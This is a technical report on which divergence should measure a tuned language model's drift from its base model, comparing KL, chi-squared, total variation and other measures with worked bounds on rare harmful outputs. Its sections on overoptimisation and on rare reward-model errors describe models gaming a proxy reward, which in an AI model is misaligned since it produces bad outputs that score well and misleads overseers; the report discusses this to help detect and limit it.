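# Which divergence should measure how far a tuned model has drifted from its base

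## What does it mean to measure a model's drift from its base?

A language model answers a prompt by drawing at random from many possible responses, some more likely than others. After the initial training on text, developers usually tune the model further. People or programs score its responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Tuning moves probability from some responses to others, and the size of that movement is the model's drift from its base, the model before tuning. Developers measure drift with a divergence, a formula that compares two probability distributions and gives zero when they are identical and a larger number when they differ. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in one of its two directions. Several other formulas exist, and they can rank the same changes in quite different orders.

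The base model, π0, is the model before the tuning in question, and the tuned model, π, is the result. Papers on reinforcement learning call them the reference policy and the policy. Which model counts as the base varies. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), notes that the reference is most often a model that already follows instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A drift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which base model was used.

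Both models generate a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) expresses the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Small changes in token probabilities therefore compound. If tuning makes every token of a 500-token response 1 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times more likely.

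A model has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, so its drift can differ from prompt to prompt. Developers report a single figure by averaging the drift over some collection of prompts, which Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) write as a distribution ρ in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. A model that changed only on medical questions will show almost no drift over a set of programming questions, whichever divergence is used.

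### Reward minus a penalty

Divergences enter training through an objective with two parts:

J(π) = (expected reward of π's responses) − β × (divergence of π from π0)

Both parts are averages over the prompt distribution. The reward comes from a model that imitates human ratings or from a program that checks the answer. The regularisation strength, β, sets how heavily movement away from the reference distribution is penalised (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Only the reward counts when β is zero, and the model hardly moves when β is very large.

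The penalty is easy to calculate for reverse KL, the usual divergence. A sampled response loses β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier tuning has made it. The training library open-instruct sets β to 0.05 by default, so a response that has become ten times likelier loses 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.115 units of reward. Whether that is a strong deterrent depends on the scale of the rewards.

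β need not stay fixed. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, describes how the first paper to apply RLHF to language models picked a target KL and let a controller chase it. Drift above the target raised β and drift below it lowered β, by at most 2 percent a step. Runs with different random seeds then landed on the same KL, which made them comparable. Later practice went back to a small constant β, or to none.

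### Why developers care about drift

The oldest worry is overoptimisation. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and a model optimised far enough against it produces bad responses that score well. Lambert's examples are mathematical reasoning that one can follow to an extremely wrong answer, repeated text, sudden switches of language, and strings of special characters. The base model rarely produces such responses, so a penalty on drift discourages them.

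Tuning can also make a model lose abilities it already had. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective makes no reference to the base model, which allows catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose work Lambert summarises, compared models tuned in several ways and found that the KL between base and tuned model predicted the loss on earlier tasks with an R² of 0.96. They measured that KL only on prompts from the new task, which makes the fit more surprising and the measurement easy to do.

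A tuned model may keep its abilities but lose variety, giving one kind of answer where the base gave five. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks KL in both directions for this reason. It argues that reverse KL penalizes a model for giving responses that are unlikely under the base, but penalizes it little for no longer giving valid ones, so a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" solutions with little increase in reverse KL while forward KL rises.

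An auditor who receives a tuned model and its base, but wasn't involved in the training, wants to know whether anything important changed, and where. Developers do a crude version of this check on their own runs. According to Lambert, they watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The curve is useful even when training has no KL penalty. In a run that Lambert shows as healthy, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 was trained with the penalty coefficient β set to zero, and the logged KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased.

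### Practice in 2026

Reverse KL to the reference model is the default penalty in training from human feedback, and Lambert says most implementations use it as of 2026. Other regularisers have tended to last only one generation of models.

Many reasoning models, by contrast, which learn from rewards that a program can verify, are trained without the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese model of that name, describes removing the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", and according to Lambert the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance without the term. Part of the reason is that a program checking a sum is harder to exploit than a model imitating human taste, so overoptimisation is less of a risk.

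Some training of this kind still uses the penalty, though. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a reverse KL term and varies its strength by domain, reporting that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, trained without one, but Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL term made collapses less severe while lowering reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle with data from out-of-date copies of itself. Training was unstable without a KL term. Two ways of adding the term made it stable and two others did not, so how the penalty was implemented mattered as much as whether there was one.

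Much of the attention has moved to another kind of drift. In large training runs, one copy of the model, the sampler, generates responses while another learns from them, and their probabilities differ. Zhang attributes this to the sampler being some steps out of date and to its software computing slightly different probabilities even from identical parameters. Zhang proposes computing the KL penalty against the sampler instead of a separate reference model. Ivison and colleagues ignore tokens where the approximate total variation between the two copies is too large, and *GLM-5* ignores tokens whose probability ratio falls outside the range from one half to two. These methods all control drift from the sampler, but a model can stay very close to its sampler at every update and still finish far from its base.

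### The measures

Most of the candidates start from the density ratio, the tuned model's probability of a response divided by the base model's:

t(y) = π(y | x) / π0(y | x)

A ratio of 1 means that tuning left the response alone, 10 that it made the response ten times likelier, and 0 that the response is gone. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0, applies it to the ratio, and averages the result over the base model's responses:

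D(π‖π0) = average over y from π0 of f(t(y))

The ratio averages 1 under the base model because the tuned model's probabilities sum to 1. A convex function's average is at least its value at the average, so the divergence cannot fall below f(1), which is zero. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) adds a term for responses that the base gives zero probability, where the ratio has no finite value. For reverse KL, this term is infinite if the tuned model gives any such response a nonzero probability, and for total variation it is half the total probability the tuned model gives these responses.

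Reverse KL, written KL(π‖π0), is the sum over responses of π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)), which is the average log ratio over the tuned model's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat of reverse KL means that a typical response from the tuned model is about 2.7 times as likely under the tuned model as under the base. Forward KL, written KL(π0‖π), is the sum of π0(y) ln(π0(y)/π(y)), an average over the base model's responses. It is infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to any response the base can produce.

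The Jeffreys divergence adds the KL divergences in both directions, sometimes with unequal weights, so it is infinite whenever either of them is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each model with their equal mixture m = ½(π + π0). It equals ½KL(π‖m) + ½KL(π0‖m) and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Chi-squared is the sum of (π(y) − π0(y))²/π0(y). Dividing by π0(y) makes a given change count for more on a response that is rarer under the base. Total variation is half the sum of |π(y) − π0(y)|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of responses. So if a behaviour can be described as a set of responses, its frequency cannot have changed by more than the total variation.

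The formula for f alone doesn't make it obvious what each measure penalizes, so the table also gives the penalty for a response that has become ten times as likely and for one whose probability has fallen to zero, both per unit of base probability.

| Measure | f(t) | Charge at t = 10 | Charge at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t ln t | 14.0 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −ln t | 6.7 | infinite |
| Jeffreys | (t − 1) ln t | 20.7 | infinite |
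| Jensen-Shannon | ½[t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2)] | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 81 | 1 |
| Total variation | ½ ∣t − 1∣ | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Adding any multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because t − 1 averages zero under the base. For the two KL directions, we can therefore replace t ln t with t ln t − t + 1, and −ln t with t − 1 − ln t. Every response then contributes zero or more, so the contributions can be compared. Amos (2026) uses the same identity in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* to stop rounding errors from swamping a small KL.

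The maximum density ratio, one of two measures outside the family, is the largest value of t(y). It involves no averaging, so a single response can determine its value, however rare that response is. KL is no substitute because, as Amos remarks, a small KL does not bound every probability ratio.

The Wasserstein distance, unlike any f-divergence, depends on a distance d(y, y′) between responses. To turn the base model's distribution into the tuned model's, we can move probability from some responses to others. Multiply each amount moved by the distance it travels and add up the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any way of moving the probability can achieve. An f-divergence depends only on the probabilities, so if those are the same, it has the same value whether the tuned model has replaced "yes" with "yes, it is" or with "no". The Wasserstein distance can distinguish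 these cases, provided that someone has supplied a sensible d.

### Names that change meaning

In this report, forward KL means KL(π0‖π), with the base model first, and reverse KL means KL(π‖π0), with the tuned model first. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *ARMOR* follow the same convention. Many papers do not, so a reader moving between papers can easily apply a result to the wrong divergence.

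Most usage follows Amos's rule that one distribution is fixed, training adjusts the other, and "forward" puts the fixed one first. But the fixed distribution varies between papers. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL with the current sampling policy as the fixed distribution, while *CPGD* (2025) uses the previous policy. Both papers discuss how to keep a single update small, so their findings on which direction works better provide little evidence about drift from the base over a whole run.

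Fitting problems cause more confusion because the fixed distribution is a target that the model should come to resemble. Go and colleagues call KL(p‖π) forward and KL(π‖p) reverse, where p is the target. Training with a reverse KL penalty is also a fitting problem, because maximising reward minus β times KL(π‖π0) is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖p), where p is made by multiplying each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling. So "reverse KL" can mean the penalty, measured from the base, or the whole objective, measured from the target, and Lambert's chapter uses it for both.

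The common statement that supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL also depends on the reference distribution. Fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the distribution of its training examples. The forward KL from the base model generally goes up during training, since the model starts out identical to its base and moves away. The terms "mode-seeking" (concentrating on a few likely outputs of a distribution) and "mass-covering" (giving probability to all of them) are ambiguous in the same way unless the distribution is named.

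The names "forward" and "reverse" KL can switch even within one paper. Go and colleagues first define KL and reverse KL for two arbitrary distributions in a stated order. When they substitute the model and the target for those distributions, the divergence they had called reverse appears in their table as forward. The table is correct, and they state which convention it follows.

The constants in these definitions also vary. Wu and colleagues define chi-squared with f(t) = (t − 1)², as here, while *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) includes a factor of one half, so its values are half as large. The factor matters more when chi-squared is only one part of a penalty. Both papers discuss the sum of chi-squared and reverse KL, and at the same β their sums weight the two parts differently. For Jensen-Shannon, the tables in Wu and colleagues and in Go and colleagues both give an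 f twice the one above, which raises the maximum from 0.69 to 1.39. The notation for the penalty weight varies too, and β can mean something else. Wu and colleagues write the weight as 1/η, Lambert's chapter often writes λ, and *GLM-5*, having removed the penalty, sets β = 2 for the limit on its probability ratios.

### Three answers and three tuned models

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, and that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Tuning might produce any of three models:

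- A = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), which makes the rare answer ten times likelier.
- B = (0.59, 0.40, 0.01), which shifts the same amount of probability between the two common answers.
- C = (0.51, 0.49, 0), which never gives the rare answer.

For the Wasserstein distance, let the first two answers lie 1 apart, as near-paraphrases might, and let the third lie 10 from both.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
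| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 0.149 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL | 0.076 | 0.017 | infinite |
| Jeffreys | 0.225 | 0.033 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Chi-squared | 0.827 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Wasserstein | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Maximum density ratio | 10 | 1.18 | 1.02 |

Total variation is the same for A and B because each moves 0.09 of probability, and the measure doesn't depend on where that probability goes. Reverse KL is nine times larger for A than for B, and chi-squared is twenty-five times larger. The rare answer contributes 0.81 of A's total chi-squared of 0.827, because its change of 0.09 is squared and divided by 0.01. Forward KL is only four and a half times larger for A. The rare answer again contributes most of A's total, 0.067 of 0.076, but a tenfold increase in probability adds far less to forward KL than to chi-squared.

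The pattern reverses for model C, which is infinitely far from the base by forward KL and Jeffreys but the closest of the three by reverse KL, chi-squared, Jensen-Shannon and total variation. Its maximum density ratio of 1.02 does not show that an answer has disappeared. The Wasserstein distance places C slightly above B, because a hundredth of the probability moved ten times as far. That ranking depends on setting the third answer's distance from the others at 10. If the distance were 1, A and B would tie at 0.09 and C would fall to 0.01, the same figures as total variation.

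The infinities should be interpreted with some caution because, as Go and colleagues note, a standard language model gives every text some positive probability. A real model C would therefore make the third answer extremely rare but not impossible. If C gave that answer a probability of one in a million, the forward KL would be 0.082, barely more than A's 0.076. At one in a trillion, it would be 0.22. Forward KL does increase as the tuned model makes an answer rarer, but it increases slowly if the answer was already rare in the base model.

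None of the eight measures depends on whether a change was good. If the third answer is instructions for making a nerve agent, A is the outcome that safety teams fear most and C is the one they are working towards, yet forward KL ranks C as the larger drift. If the third answer is instead the only correct proof of a theorem, A is an improvement and C is damage, but every number in the table stays the same.

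## What does a small divergence guarantee about rare, harmful behaviour?

Suppose a base model answers some prompt with usable instructions for a nerve agent once in a million tries, and an auditor knows only that the tuned model's divergence from the base is at most 0.1. The tuned model could give those instructions at most about once in a million tries under one choice of divergence, but about one time in four under another.

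### Reducing every response to two outcomes

Let p be the base model's probability of a harmful response and q the tuned model's. Replace each response by a label, "harmful" or "harmless". The divergence between the two models' labels cannot exceed the divergence between their full distributions, because throwing away detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. This is the data processing inequality, and for an f-divergence it reads:

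D(π‖π0) ≥ p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The convexity argument that shows an f-divergence is never negative also proves this if we apply it separately to the harmful responses, whose average density ratio under the base model is q/p, and to the harmless ones. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to turn an inequality about two outcomes into one about every possible event.

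The two sides of the two-outcome inequality are equal if tuning multiplies the probability of every harmful response by q/p and that of every harmless one by (1 − q)/(1 − p). A tuned model could do this, so the largest q that satisfies the inequality is the true worst case, not an overestimate.

The two-outcome problem is easy to solve for most of the measures:

- Total variation is |q − p|, so q can reach p + ε.
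- Chi-squared is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so q can reach p + √(εp(1 − p)).
- Forward KL is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). When p is tiny only −ln(1 − q) matters, which gives q of about 1 − exp(−ε).
- Reverse KL is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The term q ln(q/p) dominates, so q is roughly ε/ln(1/p).
- A maximum density ratio of e^ε caps every harmful response at e^ε times its base probability, and therefore caps their total at p·e^ε.

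The formula for reverse KL is only a guide to how the bound scales. For a one-in-a-million event and ε = 0.1, it gives 0.007, while the exact bound is 0.012. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the two-outcome KL has no analytic inverse, although a computer can invert it numerically. The values in the table are computed this way where necessary, with ε = 0.1 throughout.

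| Measure | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total variation | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Forward KL | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Reverse KL | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.0068 |
| Jeffreys | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.0064 |
| Chi-squared | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Maximum density ratio of e^0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000000011 |

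Under total variation, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, the bound on the tuned model's probability of a behaviour, q, hardly depends on the base model's probability, p. A response that the base model would never give in practice could appear one time in ten after tuning. The reverse KL bound falls with p, but only logarithmically. Reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the bound by a factor of between five and six. The chi-squared bound falls with the square root of p, so the same change lowers it about a thousandfold. Only the maximum density ratio gives a bound proportional to p.

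The table omits the Wasserstein distance because its bound depends on the distance between responses. If every harmful response lies at least δ from every harmless one, raising the harmful total from p to q requires a Wasserstein distance of at least δ(q − p), so if the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, q is at most p + ε/δ. This bound is useless if a harmful recipe differs from a harmless one by a single digit and the chosen distance places the two very close together, because δ is then tiny.

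### The same number is not the same strictness

A limit of 0.1 allows a different amount of drift under each divergence. It is a tenth of the maximum for total variation and about a seventh for Jensen-Shannon, while the KL divergences and chi-squared have no maximum. Limiting the maximum ratio to e^0.1 is much stricter than the other limits, since it also keeps reverse KL below 0.1 and total variation below 0.095.

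A fairer comparison sets each measure's limit just high enough to allow the same ordinary change. Model B in the earlier example moved 0.09 of probability between two common answers, which most developers would tolerate. With each limit set at model B's drift, the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to 0.09 under total variation, 0.017 under forward KL, 0.012 under Jensen-Shannon, 0.0040 under Jeffreys, 0.0024 under reverse KL, 0.00018 under chi-squared and 0.0000012 under the maximum density ratio. Jeffreys and reverse KL have swapped places relative to the table, as have Jensen-Shannon and the two measures below it there, but large gaps still separate chi-squared and the maximum ratio from each other and from the other measures.

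To rule out a tenfold rise in the probability of a one-in-a-million event, reverse KL would have to stay below about 0.000014 and chi-squared below 0.000081. Both limits are proportional to the event's probability under the base model, so ruling out the same rise for an event a thousand times rarer requires limits a thousand times smaller.

### Why an average is a weak guarantee

Reverse KL gives such a weak guarantee here because it averages the log density ratio over the tuned model's responses. In its worst case for the one-in-a-million event, the ratio is about 9.4 on 1.2 percent of those responses and slightly below zero on the rest, which averages to 0.1.

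Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, worked out what it would take to repair this. They compare a model with a "safe" one that never saw a particular copyrighted work, and want to limit how often the model reproduces it. A cap on the maximum density ratio does this directly, as above. For KL they have to assume that the log ratio is concentrated, meaning that it stays within a fraction η of its mean except with probability δ. Then

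q ≤ exp((1 + η) KL) × p + δ

δ is added to the bound, so it has to be as small as the probability of the harm one wants to exclude. For a one-in-a-million event, one would have to show that the log ratio stays within its limit on all but about a millionth of the tuned model's responses, which is hardly easier than measuring the harm itself.

Even the maximum density ratio gives only a relative guarantee. Vyas and colleagues consider a prompt that contains the protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model also prints it, so p is close to 1 and the bound doesn't rule out copying. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the condition and still enable verbatim copying. Similarly, if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) already works on the base model, a small drift from that base doesn't guarantee that the tuned model will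 resist it.

Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. An average KL of 0.1 still limits the overall rate of harm across the collection, by the same two-outcome argument. But if one prompt makes up a thousandth of the collection, its own KL could be 100. Something similar can happen within a response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two models that differ by a KL of 1 in a single context and agree everywhere else. The KL for whole responses equals the probability of reaching that context, which can be arbitrarily small. Even a very low limit on the whole-response KL therefore doesn't limit the KL in the worst context.

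### How the measures bound one another

A guarantee under one measure often implies a guarantee under another, but usually not vice versa. In the table, M is the maximum density ratio and the diameter is the largest distance between any two responses.

| Inequality | Case where the converse fails |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared ≤ M − 1 | A response rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷: chi-squared is 0.01, M is 100,000 |
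| Reverse KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) | A response rises from one in a million to 0.012: reverse KL is 0.1, chi-squared is 142 |
| Total variation ≤ √(KL/2) | A response rises from e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 0.01: total variation is 0.01, reverse KL is 9.9 |
| Wasserstein ≤ diameter × total variation | Many small local shifts: Wasserstein is near zero, total variation is 0.32 |

A probability as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can arise in ordinary text. A 500-token text has about that probability if the base model gives each of its tokens a one-in-seven chance.

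*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that reverse KL is at most ln(1 + chi-squared). Reverse KL is the average of ln t over the tuned model's outputs, where t is the tuned model's density divided by the base's. Because the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the average of t over the same outputs, and that average equals 1 + chi-squared.

Forward KL is not part of this chain. It limits total variation, but it can be large even when chi-squared, reverse KL or the maximum ratio is small, as with model C.

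Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of KL in either direction. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that its constant is the best possible, but how tight the bound is varies from case to case. According to Li and colleagues, it is tight when two distributions differ evenly across the vocabulary and loose when a few tokens account for the difference. Models A and B show the same contrast. Both have a total variation of 0.09, but Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.091 for B and 0.27 for A.

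Pinsker's inequality is also useless for large drifts, since, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out, it permits a total variation of 1 once KL reaches 2. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality covers that range:

total variation ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

This bound is below 1 for any finite KL. A slightly weaker version, 1 − ½exp(−KL), is also common. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) combines it with Pinsker's inequality in an analysis of RLHF and finds that the two bounds cross at a KL of about 1.63. For rare events, though, using total variation is a mistake. At a reverse KL of 0.1, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any event to rise by up to 0.22, nearly twenty times the 0.012 that the direct calculation gives for a one-in-a-million event.

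*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives a counterexample for the last row of the table. It adds ripples to the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so that the density becomes 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, the ripples become finer and probability has to move a shorter distance, so the Wasserstein distance, 1/(2πn), goes to zero. Total variation stays at 1/π, or about 0.32, however fine the ripples are. Similarly, a tuned model that replaced a large share of its answers with near-identical rewordings would be close to its base in Wasserstein distance but far from it in total variation.

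Total variation and the Wasserstein distance are equal when any two different responses are exactly 1 apart (*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2025). If distances have no upper limit, the inequality in the table fails. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) cites an example in which 1/n of the probability moves a distance of n. As n grows, total variation approaches zero while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

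### From events to scores

Harm often comes in degrees, so an auditor may care more about the average of a score, such as a toxicity rating, than about how often one event occurs. Each divergence limits how much this average can change for a different kind of score.

When a score is bounded, its average can differ between the base and tuned models by at most the score's range times the total variation between them. On a scale from 0 to 100, a total variation of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 2 points.

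Chi-squared needs only a finite variance under the base model:

change in average ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of the score under the base)

The event bound is the special case in which harmful responses score 1 and the rest score 0. This score has variance p(1 − p), so the bound is again p + √(εp(1 − p)). It shrinks with p because a rare event has a small variance. By similar reasoning, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that chi-squared measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the base model's responses carries over to the tuned model's. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the base model's responses and chi-squared is 3, its average absolute error on the tuned model's responses is at most 0.1 × √(1 + 3), or 0.2.

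The Wasserstein distance limits how much the average of a smoothly changing score can shift. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance between responses, its average changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance (Gibbs and Su). A length penalty might meet this condition under a distance that counts words, but a harmfulness score that jumps when one word changes would need a very large L.

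KL needs a light-tailed score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the score's tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

change in average ≤ √(2σ² × reverse KL)

If the score has somewhat heavier, "sub-gamma" tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to KL itself. Forward KL gives the same kind of bound, but it depends on the score's tails under the tuned model, which nobody knows before tuning.

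A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small change in a score's average, even if the score has finite variance under the base model. For example, a score of 1,000 for a one-in-a-million response and 0 for everything else has a variance of almost exactly 1 under the base and an average of 0.001. A tuned model within a reverse KL of 0.1 can raise that average to nearly 12, while one within a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 can raise it only to 0.32. Errors in a reward model can be similarly rare and large, which is one reason to doubt that limiting KL prevents reward hacking.

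### Best-of-n sampling under each measure

We can check these bounds using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model, scores them with a reward model and returns the best. This leaves the weights unchanged but produces a new distribution over responses, and we can calculate how far it is from the base distribution.

If we rank the base model's responses by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the rank u of a random base response is uniformly distributed. The best of n responses has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio because the base density is 1. With n = 16, the top response becomes 16 times likelier and the median response about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the appropriate function of this ratio gives the formulas below, most of which Mroueh tabulates. The last column shows how likely a one-in-a-million event could become if each measure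 were limited to its value at n = 16.

| Measure | Formula | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 | Largest q at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 0.17 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 12.2 | 249 | 0.999995 |
| Jeffreys | (n − 1)²/n | 2.25 | 14.1 | 254 | 0.89 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 7.3 | 127 | 0.0027 |
| Total variation | (1 − 1/n) × n^(−1/(n − 1)) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
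| Maximum density ratio | n | 4 | 16 | 256 | 0.000016 |

Best-of-16 cannot reach most of the probabilities in the last column. It must draw a harmful response before it can return one, and the chance of drawing one in 16 tries is at most 16p. The maximum density ratio gives exactly this bound. The reverse KL bound is ten thousand times higher because it must hold for every model with the same KL of 1.84, including one whose drift went entirely into making the harmful response more likely.

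KL is much better at bounding the average reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the base model, the best of 16 samples averages 1.77 standard deviations above the base mean. Mroueh's KL bound gives 1.92 and the chi-squared bound gives 2.69. Mroueh proves that no training algorithm can beat the KL bound when the reward is light-tailed, so the square-root relationship between reward and KL that several experiments had reported partly reflects a mathematical limit. For total variation, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.96 and Bretagnolle-Huber gives 0.92, while the true value is 0.78.

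How fast drift grows with n also depends on the measure. Going from 16 samples to 256 adds 2.7 nats of reverse KL but multiplies forward KL by 20, because low-ranked responses almost disappear. If the distance between two responses is their difference in reward rank, the Wasserstein distance is n/(n + 1) − ½, which is 0.44 at n = 16 and always below 0.5.

All of these formulas assume that ties are negligible. Many papers treated the reverse KL formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound. In the paper's example, where the model has two equally likely answers and the reward prefers one, the true KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response.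 For long answers, where no single response has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 at n = 16, but for a multiple-choice question the formula may be badly wrong. Mroueh extends the result to the other f-divergences, whose formulas are also upper bounds when responses can tie.

### The worst outcome in N

So far the harmful event has been fixed in advance. A safety team may instead want to know how bad the worst response in a million, or a billion, will be. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that a small KL and a small Wasserstein distance together are not enough to answer this. They compared the inputs a model receives in evaluation with those it receives in deployment, but their proposition covers any two distributions of a risk score, so it also applies to a base model and a tuned one.

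Their construction is simple. Let the base scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that one score in N exceeds ln N. The other distribution is the same except that, with probability 2/N, it adds ln N + D to the score. At least two scores in N now exceed ln N + D, so the one-in-N score has risen by at least D. The cost of this change is tiny:

- The KL divergence, with the altered distribution first, is at most (3/N) ln(1 + 2e^D).
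- The Wasserstein distance is at most 2(ln N + D)/N.

For N = 1 million and D = 10, these are 0.000032 and 0.000048, while the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8. For any fixed D, both bounds approach zero as N grows.

Chi-squared has the same problem. In this construction it is about 4e^D/N, which is 0.09 in the example and approaches zero as N grows. Only the maximum density ratio stays large, at about 2e^D (44,000 in the example) for any N.

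Schwarzer and Niekum also give two conditions that would limit how much the one-in-N score can worsen. If tuning makes exceeding any high score threshold at most ρ times as likely as before, the new one-in-N score is no worse than the old one-in-ρN score. The one-in-N score can also shift only so far if there is a limit on the farthest that any probability has to move, rather than on the average distance, which the ordinary Wasserstein measure uses.

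KL can still be useful when N is known, because the proposition fixes the size of the divergence first and then picks a large enough N. For a fixed N, a KL much smaller than 1/N keeps the probability of a one-in-N outcome roughly unchanged. For a system that will give a billion responses, that means a KL well below a billionth of a nat.

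## Can each measure be computed for a language model?

Computing a divergence exactly requires both models' probabilities for every possible response, and there are far too many responses to enumerate. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts the vocabulary of a modern language model at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Even the smaller vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹¹⁴ different responses of 1,000 tokens.

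Calculating the probability of a given response takes little compute, because running a model once over the text gives the probability of every token. So we can draw a few hundred responses, calculate the density ratio t for each, and average some function of t. The measures differ in which model must generate the responses.

| Measure | Draw responses from | Quantity to average |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Tuned model | ln t |
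| Forward KL | Base model | −ln t |
| Jeffreys | Both | The sum of the two averages above |
| Jensen-Shannon | Both | Half of ln(2t/(1 + t)) over tuned responses, plus half of ln(2/(1 + t)) over base responses |
| Chi-squared | Tuned model | t − 1 |
| Total variation | Tuned model | 1 − 1/t if t is above 1, otherwise 0 |
| Wasserstein | Both | The distance between responses, under the cheapest matching of the two batches |
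| Maximum density ratio | Either | None; the largest t so far is only a lower bound |

The Wasserstein distance is the only measure that can be computed without probabilities. It requires only a distance between responses, but matching the responses takes a lot of computation for large batches. The Sinkhorn algorithm approximates the matching. Total variation is easy to estimate because each response contributes a number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 responses, the standard error is at most 0.005, however far the model has drifted.

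### From tokens to whole responses

The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging both sides gives the chain rule, which Li and colleagues prove. Under this rule, the KL between whole responses is the sum, over positions, of the average KL between the two models' next-token distributions. The preceding text has to come from the tuned model for reverse KL and from the base model for forward KL. Measuring reverse KL at every token of a human-written document gives a sensible number, but it isn't the reverse KL between the models' responses.

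The other measures do not add up like this. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position. The base model gives them equal probability, and the tuned model gives them about 57 and 43 percent, whatever tokens came before.

| Measure | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Chi-squared | 0.02 | 0.22 | 6.2 | 4 × 10⁸ |
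| Total variation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Maximum density ratio | 1.14 | 3.8 | 560,000 | 3 × 10⁵⁷ |

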